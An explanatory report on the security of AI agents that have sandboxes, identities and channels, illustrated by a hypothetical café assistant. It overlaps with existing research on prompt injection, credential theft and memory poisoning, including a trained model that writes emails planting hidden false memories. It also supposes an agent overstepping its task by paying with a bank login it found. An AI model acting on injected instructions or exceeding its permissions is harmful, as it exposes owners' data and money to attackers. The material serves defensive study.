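# The security of AI agents that have a sandbox, a persistent identity and communication channels

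## What is an agent with a sandbox, an identity and communication channels?

An AI agent is a running system in which a model chooses actions and surrounding software carries them out. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A chatbot uses such a model to answer people's questions. An agent can use the same model to send mail, run programs, change files and book deliveries, and can keep doing so for weeks without a person watching each step. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identifies this direct contact with the world as the main difference between agents and chatbots. The paper adds that agents differ from traditional software because they can work from instructions that leave much unspecified.

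That flexibility is useful, but it makes agents hard to secure. A reviewer can predict fairly well what an ordinary program will do by reading its code, whereas an agent's next action depends on the text it received most recently, some of which comes from strangers.

How common such agents are depends on how much freedom they have. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted a selection of companies for a framework that the Australian government commissioned. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) reports two main patterns in mid-2026: internal agents whose output staff or automatic tests can check, and customer-facing agents with a narrow job and strict limits. Agents with a broad remit and a lot of autonomy were appearing mostly among consumers, who don't need a risk department's approval to run one. OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, is a well-known example.

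In a hypothetical case of this freer kind, Dana runs a café and owns an assistant that arranges its deliveries. The assistant runs in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. It has its own mailbox, access to Dana's calendar and a file of notes about suppliers. The model it depends on runs on the servers of the company that offers the model. The assistant corresponds mostly with another agent, which belongs to the café's supplier of coffee and milk. Dana allows the assistant to agree delivery times but not to pay invoices.

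### The four parts and the harness

Dana's assistant has a model core, a sandbox, an identity and a set of channels. A fifth element, the harness, joins them.

The model core is the foundation model (a general-purpose model that many products build on) that reads the agent's context and chooses its next action. The context is the text the model can read at a given moment. It has a maximum length, so something has to select what goes in. The model core produces only text, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself.

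The sandbox is the environment in which the agent's code runs, and it limits what that code can read, change and reach. Dana's virtual machine is one of several types. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, notes that a sandbox also makes failures easier to reproduce and undo. However, a sandbox does not stop the assistant from sending a harmful email through its own mailbox, because Dana deliberately gave it that access.

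The agent's identity is the identifier, keys and records that let others recognise it as the same agent over time. For Dana's assistant, these include its mail address, its mailbox password and the supplier's record of past orders. The password is a credential, meaning a secret or signed statement that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission.

A channel is any path, such as mail, by which one party can affect an agent or be affected by it. Shared files and calendars are also channels, since anyone who can add an entry to Dana's calendar can put text where the assistant may read it. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had rarely connected their agents to one another deliberately, but agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

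The harness is the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tool calls and stores the agent's persistent state, which is the memory, files and instructions that survive from one session to the next. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can use, such as a calendar lookup. The harness also sets limits on the agent, such as a maximum number of steps, a spending ceiling and a time limit. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the control loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold", while Zhou and colleagues use "harness" for the whole runtime. The wider sense suits security better, because an attacker can exploit a weakness in any part of the runtime.

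### From an incoming message to a reply

Suppose the supplier's agent writes that the supplier cannot deliver on Thursday, and attaches a spreadsheet of free slots. The harness fetches the message from the mailbox and assembles a context from Dana's standing instructions, the notes on this supplier, a description of each available tool and the new message. The model core receives all of this as one sequence of text.

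The model core then produces a request. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual method to the function calling that OpenAI introduced in 2023. Developers give the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a fixed format for its inputs. The model can respond with structured text that names a function and fills in its inputs, and separate software parses that text and executes the call. Here the request names the tool that runs code and includes a short script to list the free slots in the spreadsheet.

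The harness checks the request against the assistant's permissions. If they allow it, the harness runs the script in the sandbox, adds the script's output to the context and calls the model again. The model core then outputs a request for Dana's Friday appointments. An outside service hosts the calendar, so this request leaves the virtual machine as egress (network traffic out of the sandbox) and carries a credential for the calendar. The calendar shows that Dana is free at seven on Friday. On its third turn, the model core outputs a request to send a reply accepting that time, and the harness sends the reply from the assistant's mailbox. The harness then saves a note that the supplier has moved this week's delivery to Friday.

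Reid and colleagues describe the cycle as planning, acting and observing, and say it distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a model. They use "planning" to describe a pattern in the output, without implying human-like understanding.

Dana could add a pause to this cycle. Zhou and colleagues found three common arrangements. The harness asks a person before each consequential action, shows the result afterwards, or stops only when it detects a sign of risk, such as an irreversible step. Asking every time gives the most control if the person reads each request, but Reid and colleagues warn that people who face repeated requests start approving them without reading.

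This route crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data or control passes between parties or components that are trusted differently. The supplier's message crosses one when it enters the context, and the model core's output crosses another when the harness turns it into a command. The script's output also needs care because it derives from a file that an outsider wrote. The saved note needs care because text from today's message will be part of the context in later sessions, when nobody may remember where it came from.

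### Model, instance and persistent agent

For security purposes, the model, a running copy of it and the assistant that someone has known for months are three different things, although people use the same product name for all of them in everyday speech.

Many agents can share one trained model. An agent instance is one running agent with its own context. Chan and colleagues compare instances to operating system processes, since one program can run many times with different data and for different users. It may therefore be right to treat two instances of the same model quite differently. Dana's assistant and the supplier's agent might well use the same model but have opposing interests in a dispute over a late delivery. They would also share the model's weaknesses, so a message that misleads one has a fair chance of misleading the other.

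A persistent agent continues through a series of instances. Dana's assistant can finish a session in the evening and start a new one in the morning with the same mailbox, notes and permissions. It can also continue after the machine it runs on is gone. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li et al., 2026), a white paper on network design, notes that an agent may run on several devices, migrate between them and act for different principals at different times. A network address or device name is then not enough to identify which agent is acting, or for whom.

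If the provider replaces the model with a new version, the assistant keeps its address, its credentials and its reputation with the supplier, but the part that chooses its actions has changed. The supplier has good reason to treat it as the same agent for past orders, but much less reason to assume that it will respond to a misleading message as it did last month. For the same reason, Dana's earlier tests of the assistant lose some of their value.

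### Owners, non-owners, providers and peers

An agent's owner is the person or organisation that configures it and can change or withdraw its permissions. Dana is the assistant's owner. A non-owner is anyone else who can reach the agent through a channel. For the assistant, this includes the café's customers, a delivery driver and people who send it junk mail. Most non-owners mean no harm, and the assistant has to act on some of their requests to be useful.

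The model provider is the company that supplies the model core. In Dana's case it also runs the model, so the harness sends each context it assembles to the provider's servers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model without changing anything on Dana's machine. A peer agent is another agent that the assistant exchanges messages or work with. The supplier's agent is a peer with a different owner.

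In computer security, a principal is a person, organisation, service or agent to which permissions can be attached. Reid and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The broad sense is useful in practice because it lets the assistant be a principal with fewer permissions than Dana. The harness can record all these roles exactly, but the model core is less dependable. According to Reid and colleagues, developers typically train language models for one user in one context, and the models do not reliably keep different parties' information apart.

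Two open protocols standardise much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, gives agents a common way to use tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, gives agents a common way to delegate work to each other.

Since the July 2026 release, MCP no longer maintains sessions itself. A server that needs continuity can issue an explicit reference, which the model passes back with its next call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application is responsible for any lasting state. A2A treats the other agent as opaque. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the client sees a published description of the agent and the progress of the task, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. If an attacker took control of the supplier's agent, Dana's assistant could not discover this by inspecting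 the agent through A2A. It could judge only from the agent's messages and conduct.

### What "secure" means for such an agent

Security consists of several properties, and an agent can have some without the others. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three traditional properties of information security. The other five matter especially for a system that runs code and acts for someone else.

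| Property | Meaning | A failure in Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only permitted parties can read the information | A stranger obtains Dana's appointments |
| Integrity | Nobody can alter data or instructions without permission | An outsider changes the delivery address in the assistant's notes |
| Availability | The system works when its users need it | A flood of mail keeps the assistant from placing orders |
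| Isolation | Activity in one environment affects others only through permitted paths | A script in the virtual machine reads files on the computer that hosts it |
| Authenticity | A message or party is what it claims to be | Someone else writes in the name of the supplier's agent |
| Authorisation | A principal entitled to permit an action has permitted it | The assistant pays an invoice |
| Attribution | Evidence links an action to an agent and to whoever is answerable for it | An order exists, and nobody can establish who placed it |
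| Revocability | The owner can withdraw a credential or permission before it expires | Dana cancels calendar access, and a copied credential still works |

A message can be authentic but unauthorised, as when the supplier's agent asks for a list of Dana's other suppliers, which the supplier has no right to demand. Attribution can also conflict with confidentiality, since a record that names the person behind every action reveals a lot about that person. Chan and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which a system links an agent to a legal identity but discloses that identity only to authorised parties, for instance in a legal dispute.

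### Prompt injection, least privilege and digital signatures

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material the model reads as data. If a cell in the supplier's spreadsheet of delivery slots contains an instruction to forward Dana's calendar, the model core may produce a request to do so. The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in the virtual machine, because the assistant already has the calendar access and the mailbox that the attack requires.

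This problem resembles an older one, SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models offer no equally firm separation. A harness can label a passage as untrusted, and training can make a model more likely to respect the label, but the model still processes the label and the passage together in one context.

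Least privilege is the principle of giving each person or program only the permissions that its task requires. Dana follows it by not letting the assistant make payments. An instruction that forbids payments works only if the model core follows it, and a prompt injection may override it. If the assistant has no credential for the bank, the payment fails whatever the model core outputs. Reid and colleagues saw in the companies they consulted that tight limits kept customer-facing agents under control but made them less able to solve unusual problems. Some risk remains even when the assistant has only the permissions it needs. It has to read the calendar and send mail to arrange deliveries, and those two permissions are enough to leak the calendar.

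A digital signature lets a recipient check who approved a message and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer first generates two linked numbers, a private key *sk*, which stays secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The recipient then runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which either accepts or rejects the signature. In a sound scheme, someone who knows the public key and has seen many signed messages still cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new one.

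If the supplier's agent signs its list of slots and someone changes "Friday" to "Saturday" on the way, verification fails. The check is reliable only if Dana's assistant has the supplier's real public key (how agents establish that is a separate problem) and the private key has stayed secret. Even then, a valid signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed those exact words. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make the supplier's agent send a false schedule, the signature on it will still be valid.

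## What can an attacker reach, and through which part?

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), a report on an expert workshop, treats an agent as a set of components and the connections between them. This view is useful because an attacker often enters through one component to reach something in another.

### Assets

Dana's assistant gives an attacker five targets: data, credentials, computing power, reputation and Dana's authority. The data include her appointments, her mail and the notes on suppliers.

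An attacker who copies an assistant's credentials may be able to use them from anywhere, even after losing access to the assistant. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days a misconfigured database exposed the records of more than 32,000 agents, according to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). The records included private messages and API keys, which programs use much as people use passwords.

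The computing power consists of the virtual machine and the paid access to a model, and a thief could use both at Dana's expense. Reputation matters because the supplier may accept an order without checking it if earlier orders were genuine.

Dana's authority is whatever the assistant can do in her name, such as agreeing to a delivery. An attacker can misuse it without copying anything. This authority is growing as agents get more tools that act rather than just read. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 177,436 public tools in which the share that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

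### Adversaries

An outsider needs only an agent's address to send it a malicious message. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot, let a single malicious email make it send out sensitive data without any action by the user. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites EchoLeak as evidence that such attacks are no longer confined to the laboratory.

A malicious supplier of tools or packages gains access to an agent with the owner's consent. OpenClaw users extend their agents with skills, which combine written instructions with scripts. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to OpenClaw's public library. The second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and add more skills by itself.

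A compromised peer is an agent that an attacker controls but that other agents still trust. If an attacker took over the supplier's agent, its messages would still come from the usual address and be about the usual orders.

The infrastructure operator runs the physical machine that hosts Dana's virtual machine, and can read or change the virtual machine's memory unless special hardware prevents this. Another customer on the same physical machine has less power but may pick up traces of data through shared hardware. Forough and colleagues consider both attackers in their work on confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a program's memory secret from the operator. This protection does not stop a malicious email from misleading the model core, because the protected program still reads the email.

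The agent can also cause a breach without being attacked, by acting outside its task. If Dana tells the assistant to get Thursday's delivery back, it might find a saved bank login among her files and use it to pay the supplier a rush fee. Nichols and colleagues warn that agents can exploit weaknesses on their own, and that many security systems still rely on a person to make the critical decisions or notice that something is wrong.

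### The four parts and the eight properties

The table below applies the security properties from the previous section to Dana's case. The harness has no column because it connects the parts, and it could prevent many of these failures. A dash marks a cell whose main failure belongs under another part.

| Property | Model core | Sandbox | Identity | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A reply to a customer quotes Dana's private notes | A script reads a password from a settings file | A thief logs in to the mailbox and reads old mail | A shared spreadsheet shows the supplier Dana's other orders |
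| Integrity | Text in an attachment changes the next action | A script rewrites the notes on suppliers | An intruder swaps the supplier's public key for another | A stranger edits a shared calendar entry |
| Availability | The provider withdraws the model | A runaway script fills the disk | False login attempts lock the mail account | Junk mail buries an urgent message |
| Isolation | Details from one customer's enquiry turn up in another's reply | A script reaches the host computer | One password opens the mailbox, the calendar and the supplier's shop | A shared file carries instructions from one agent to another |
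| Authenticity | The model core accepts a stranger's claim to be Dana | A malicious program takes the place of a trusted tool | An impostor signs with a stolen key | An impostor writes from a lookalike address |
| Authorisation | A supplier's request passes for Dana's wish | A script runs with administrator rights it doesn't need | A credential for reading the calendar also permits deletion | Anyone who finds a tool's address can use it |
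| Attribution | – | A script deletes the log | Two agents share one password, and nobody can tell which placed an order | A forwarded message loses its original sender |
| Revocability | The context still contains a permission that Dana withdrew | A background script runs on after Dana ends the task | A service accepts a cancelled credential | – |

### How a weakness in one part becomes a breach in another

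Suppose the password for the assistant's mailbox is in a settings file that scripts in the virtual machine can read. This may do no harm for a long time, since only the assistant runs scripts there. Then a stranger sends an enquiry with hidden instructions in the attachment. The harness adds the attachment's text to the context, and the model core follows the instructions and requests a script that reads the file. The sandbox runs the script, as Dana configured it to. The script's output adds the password to the context, and the assistant includes it in its next reply to the stranger.

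The stranger can now log in to the mailbox from another computer, without using the assistant, and ask the supplier's agent to send Friday's order to a different address. The supplier's agent accepts the request because it comes from the right mailbox and follows a long record of genuine orders. The supplier loses the goods even though nobody broke into its systems. The password still works even if Dana then deletes the virtual machine.

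Dana could keep the password outside the sandbox and let the harness log in. This would prevent an attacker from stealing the password, but an attacker who misled the model core could still use it to request a harmful email. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Dana's assistant needs all three to arrange deliveries.

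*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain in a software team where one agent reviews proposed code and another installs it. An outsider hides instructions in a comment on the code. The reviewing agent cannot verify who authorised its task, and the comment corrupts the summary the agent saves to memory. The installing agent later retrieves that summary as trusted background and releases malicious code. The scenario is hypothetical, but the paper cites separate evidence that the individual steps are realistic.

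### Are these problems new?

Like agents, ordinary cloud services hold credentials, exchange messages and run on someone else's machines. Forough and colleagues argue that agents still need their own threat model because of four structural properties. They compare agents with microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network.

#### Data can redirect the agent

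Text in an agent's context can change what the agent does next, which makes prompt injection possible. Forough and colleagues see no meaningful counterpart to this in microservices, where code that developers wrote in advance determines what happens next.

Prompt injection is a familiar kind of problem. It resembles SQL injection, and operating systems have long had to stop processors from running data as code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison with operating systems and describes the agents' version of the problem as harder. Agents lack the usual cure, which is a firm separation of data from commands.

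#### Authority is expressed in natural language

Much of what an agent is allowed to do depends on its instructions, so an attacker who can insert a convincing sentence into them may not need a credential. A microservice, by contrast, accepts a call if the caller's credential covers the operation.

Security engineers call a version of this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. How much worse the problem is for agents depends on the rule. Dana can enforce her ban on payments by withholding the bank credential. But she may also want the assistant to accept a later delivery only if the café won't run out of milk, and an ordinary permission system can't enforce that condition. Forough and colleagues' claim holds for rules that depend on judgement, but not for limits that the harness can check.

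#### State accumulates

Forough and colleagues contrast microservices, which keep little state or keep it in a well-defined form, with agents, which accumulate conversations, notes and documents indefinitely. This is their weakest claim to novelty, because the databases behind ordinary services also grow for years. They cite LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one customer reconstruct another's conversation from data left in the memory of a shared graphics processor, but failing to clear memory between users is an old mistake.

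Stored text can now act as an instruction. When a program looks up an old entry in a database of customer orders, it treats the entry only as an order, but the assistant may follow a note that was planted in its memory months earlier.

#### Delegation does not carry intent

A credential can limit a call between microservices to particular operations, but when an agent delegates a task, the task's purpose and conditions travel as text, which every agent along the way may shorten, misread or change. Suppose Dana wants an earlier delivery if it costs nothing extra. Her assistant passes on the request without the condition, and the supplier's agent books an express courier. Every credential is valid and every message is authentic, but Dana never agreed to the charge. Attestation, signed evidence of which software is running where, would not reveal the mistake.

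Each agent in a chain writes a new request based on the text it received, whereas developers decide in advance what a microservice will do with a call. Among computer systems, this is the property of agent chains most likely to be new. People also lose conditions when they pass on instructions, and a microservice's credential doesn't record a purpose either, so those problems aren't unique to agents.

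### Sixteen attacks on four agents

If many of these problems are old, existing remedies should help. Pirch and colleagues investigated this by treating the model as an untrusted user of an operating system, so the software around it must enforce limits regardless of what the model outputs. They selected the most popular GitHub project of each of four types: OpenClaw, which offers a very wide range of functions; IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation; Nanobot, which keeps its code deliberately small; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restrictive container.

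Each agent had its own virtual machine, which the team restored to the same clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded any forbidden event, such as a change to a protected file. The attacker sent messages through the agent's normal channel in eleven of the sixteen attacks and supplied a skill in the other five. The team counted an attack as a success if it worked at least once in three attempts. They mostly kept the default settings but switched on Nanobot's optional sandbox. All four agents used the same Qwen3.5 model, whose parameters anyone can download.

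The table gives the number of successful attacks, with attacks that did not apply to an agent in brackets.

| What the attacks tested | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over commands and new code | 2 | 2 | 0 (1) | 2 | 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 | 5 | 3 (2) | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox protection of files, settings and credentials | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
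| Limits on outgoing messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 | 2 | 1 (1) | 0 (1) | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** | **7 (4)** | **7 (1)** | **11** |

Sandboxing made a large difference. Nanobot blocked all five attacks in that group, while OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, blocked none. But a sandbox around the whole agent does not separate the agent's users from one another. NemoClaw puts a sandbox around OpenClaw without rewriting it, and it still failed every test of separation between users, skills and memory. None of the four agents stopped one user from getting another's data or an attacker from using the agent to message a third person.

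OpenClaw's result has several causes. Besides the missing sandbox, it had no separation between users' sessions, no filter on outgoing traffic and no protection for its logs. Pirch and colleagues also blame immature code that fell short of the project's documented security plans. OpenClaw's audit, for example, searched for a dangerous command but recognised only one way of writing it.

The model also affected how many attacks succeeded. All sixteen had originally worked on OpenClaw, but when the team repeated them unchanged with other models, eleven succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and five with GPT-5.5. IronClaw's total barely changed, from seven with Qwen to six with GPT-5.5. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model hardly affects a substantial part of the attacks. This fits the IronClaw results well, but the sixteen successes on OpenClaw clearly depended on a compliant model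 as well as a weak design. The GPT-5.5 result on OpenClaw may also understate the risk, since a determined attacker would rewrite the attacks that failed.

The totals don't rank the agents by safety. Each attack counts equally, whether it takes over the agent's code or fetches a web page, and some attacks did not apply to IronClaw because it lacks the feature they target. One success in three attempts is weak evidence of how often an attack would work. The team tested one version of each agent and left out longer chains of attacks. It also assumed that the attacker could already message the agent or get a skill installed. If Dana were the only person who could message her assistant, asking it to fetch a web page would be ordinary use. The results therefore matter most for agents that several people can contact.

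Reported flaws in OpenClaw also often involve the channels. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part they affect. The two largest groups concern the gateway, which connects the agent to its channels, and the handling of incoming messages. Such counts partly reflect which parts researchers chose to examine.

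### How many agents and tool servers can strangers reach?

Several research teams have counted the AI services that anyone on the internet can contact. Many of these services are MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems and sent each the opening message of an MCP connection. They confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication.

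Most of the open servers that the team sampled would be of little value to an attacker, because they were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one gave access to more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

Servers that required a login also had flaws. The team tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password, and found at least one flaw in each. These were the only servers, out of 2,428 with OAuth, that the team could test from start to finish, so the result may not hold for the rest.

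*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 tested MCP servers lacked OAuth, compared with 69.55% in the larger study. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. Padilla, an independent researcher, combined eleven sources in July 2026 and confirmed 640 servers, including the 414 tested. The tests left out servers that rejected the initial connection because it carried no credential, which probably raised Padilla's percentage. Such counts also go out of date quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 193 were unreachable three days later.

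An attacker may be able to use the computing power of an exposed model server. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in login. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses almost every day for a year. The number of addresses with an open Ollama server rose from 10,473 on 14 February 2025 to 16,059 on 13 February 2026. In total they found 152,137 addresses, about a quarter of which appeared on only one day. A machine can change its address, so the total may count some machines more than once. A model server is also not a complete agent, and it may not have a mailbox or anyone's credentials.

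Strangers find such services quickly. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, ran decoy AI services on one server for eight weeks from May to July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, and the decoys received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Much of this was probably routine scanning, as 71% of the addresses sent a single request and many belonged to recognised scanning services. But three addresses sent 601 requests that carried a program for collecting credentials. Because the study covered only one location for eight weeks, it cannot show how common such attacks are elsewhere.

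The evidence on complete agents is weaker. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet in late March 2026, including more than 15,000 that attackers could take over through known flaws. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites scans that found just over 900 OpenClaw gateways without authentication. These figures are second-hand and measure different things, so the number of personal agents a stranger could take over remains very uncertain.

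## How do messages and stored memory carry an attack into an agent?

A prompt injection that arrives by mail can normally influence an agent only during the session in which the agent reads it, because the message leaves the context when that session ends. But an agent with persistent state may save part of the message. The saved text then returns in later sessions, where it looks like one of the agent's own notes.

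### From a message to a lasting instruction

Suppose a stranger emails Dana's assistant what looks like a routine notice that the coffee supplier now takes orders at a new address. The harness adds the message to the context. The model core outputs a request to update the notes on the supplier, and the harness saves the change. Dana deletes the email that afternoon. A week later she asks for more coffee, the harness loads the notes, and the assistant sends the order to the stranger.

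*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) breaks this kind of attack into three steps: an agent saves outsider-influenced text to a file, the harness later reads the file back into the context, and the agent then takes a harmful action. Zha and Wang argue that reading, which security engineers usually treat as a risk to confidentiality, also threatens an agent's integrity because the text can change what the agent does next. Files that the harness loads at the start of every session or on a schedule are especially useful to an attacker, because they enter the context whatever the owner asks for.

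Memory also preserves mistakes because each update builds on the previous state. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent's memory after session *t* as Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the record of the session, including tool results and the agent's actions, and U is the memory system's update procedure. A false entry can therefore stay until something removes or displaces it. It can also multiply, because if the assistant sends an order to the false address, the record of that session contains the address and the update may save it again.

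Yang and colleagues observed such copies in all five memory systems they tested. With unoptimised attacks, 18–40% of the later sessions that retrieved planted text got at least some of it from an entry the system had written or rewritten after the original. An owner in Dana's position could therefore delete the original false note and still have a later copy in the agent's memory.

When an agent saves a malicious instruction to memory, the damage grows with the number of later tasks. An agent that follows the instruction once might forward one invoice to an attacker, but if it saves the instruction as its owner's preference, it may forward every invoice from then on. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, but people want a personal assistant to remember things.

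### One email, one false memory

Many tests of poisoned memory begin with the false entry already in the agent's memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole attack, from an email to a changed decision in a later session. The attacker could send one email, had no access to the agent and received no feedback. The paper assumed that the owner reads the agent's replies but not its tool calls or memory files.

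The test ran on a local mail server with mock accounts. Each inbox held ordinary messages and one malicious email, and the agent read them with the kind of mail tool that real users install. In foreground runs, the user asked the agent to check the mail. In background runs, a scheduler started the agent, which contacted the user only if something seemed to need attention. The team then opened a new session and asked a question related to the false memory. The cases covered health and safety, financial loss, false information, cybersecurity and disruption of everyday work.

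The team trained a small language model called MemGhost to write the emails, using an imitation of a personal agent as the target. The training rewarded emails that got the agent to save a false claim in a lasting file without revealing it in its reply. The team used 52 of its 108 cases for training and the other 56 for the main test. An attack counted as a complete success if the agent stored the claim, showed the user no sign of it and later acted on it. Other language models judged the results.

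| Model | Background: stored | Background: no visible sign | Background: complete success | Foreground: stored | Foreground: no visible sign | Foreground: complete success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
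| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 100% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |

Background runs were more dangerous for every model, mostly because the user saw less. MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly every false claim in foreground runs, but its replies usually revealed the attack because they included reasoning that other agents keep hidden. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that owners may lose one of their few chances to notice an attack as developers train agents to work quietly.

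Claude Sonnet 4.6 was least likely to store the claim, but the harness may explain part of the gap, because Sonnet ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw. With GPT-5.4, the attack also succeeded completely in 80.4% of background runs on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes, two other agents. Replacing OpenClaw's memory files with Mem0, a separate memory database, left the rate at 85.7%.

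The comparison with simpler attacks shows how much test results depend on the attacker's effort. Five handwritten types of prompt injection, adapted from earlier work, never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, though the simplest succeeded in 78.6% of background runs on Grok 4.1 Fast. A developer who tried only these five types could have concluded that GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 were safe from such attacks.

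Three existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, a filter for incoming text, missed 91.6% of the malicious emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, still stored the false claim in 49.1% of cases. AgentDoG, which audits the full record of a run, missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the Claude agent. The Meta-SecAlign figure matches 53 of 108 cases but no whole number out of 56, so that test apparently included cases used to train MemGhost, which would favour the attacker.

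Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done was simpler and did more to prevent the attack from staying hidden. When the user's request included this instruction, the rate of complete success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. With Sonnet 4.6, it fell only to 23.2%. The OpenClaw agent still stored the claim in 67.9% of runs, so the user would have had to read the report and then remove the entry. The measure also depends on a user request, which background runs don't have.

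The team chose its test cases in a way that raises the success rates. It began with 200 false memories, placed each one directly in OpenClaw's memory and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's later behaviour. The results therefore apply to false memories that already worked on one of the agents under test. Every malicious email also reached the inbox, whereas a real mail service would filter some out. The paper is still a draft, with a placeholder in its limitations section. Its conclusion includes claims about memory filters and content tagging, although the evaluation reports no test of either.

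### How long does a planted memory keep working?

Testing a false memory with one later question shows that the attack can work, but a personal agent may store hundreds of other memories before the subject comes up. Yang and colleagues followed one poisoned tool result through up to 60 sessions of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They counted only harm in later sessions, where the attacker's text could affect the agent only through memory.

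Attacks tuned to each memory system affected between 9% and 46% of later tasks of the same kind when the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna and their memories started empty. When the memories already held about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation and the tasks were of mixed kinds, the attacks affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. Letta, the memory system with the highest rate in the first test, had no failures in the second, apparently because its earlier memories kept the planted text out of the part of memory that it loads every time.

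That helps owners of well-used agents, but a low rate per task can still add up, and an attacker who wants one fraudulent payment needs the instruction to work only once. In Memora, another of the five systems, the planted text affected 5.3% of later tasks but caused harm at least once in 45% of runs.

A poisoned memory's relevance to the task matters as much as its age. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents that retrieved a poisoned memory during a closely related task used it 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1) of the time. The whole attack, including storage and retrieval, succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on related tasks and 0% to 5% on unrelated ones. A false supplier address would therefore be a much greater threat when Dana's assistant orders coffee than when it books a plumber.

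Some of the most alarming figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that poisoned memory shifted 55–67% of responses across ten agents with no defences. An earlier attack, MINJA, got its text into memory more than 95% of the time, but in settings that *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes as largely idealised. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another attack because it required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory system could prevent by removing duplicates. These criticisms of older attacks don't rule out the threat, because MemGhost needed only one email.

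### Attacks between agents

A message from a peer agent enters the context the same way a stranger's email does, but the agent may give it more weight. If an attacker took over a supplier's agent and used it to send a request to "update the ordering procedure", the receiving agent might trust the request because dozens of earlier messages from that peer were accurate. The model has no separate test for whether a peer is entitled to make such a request.

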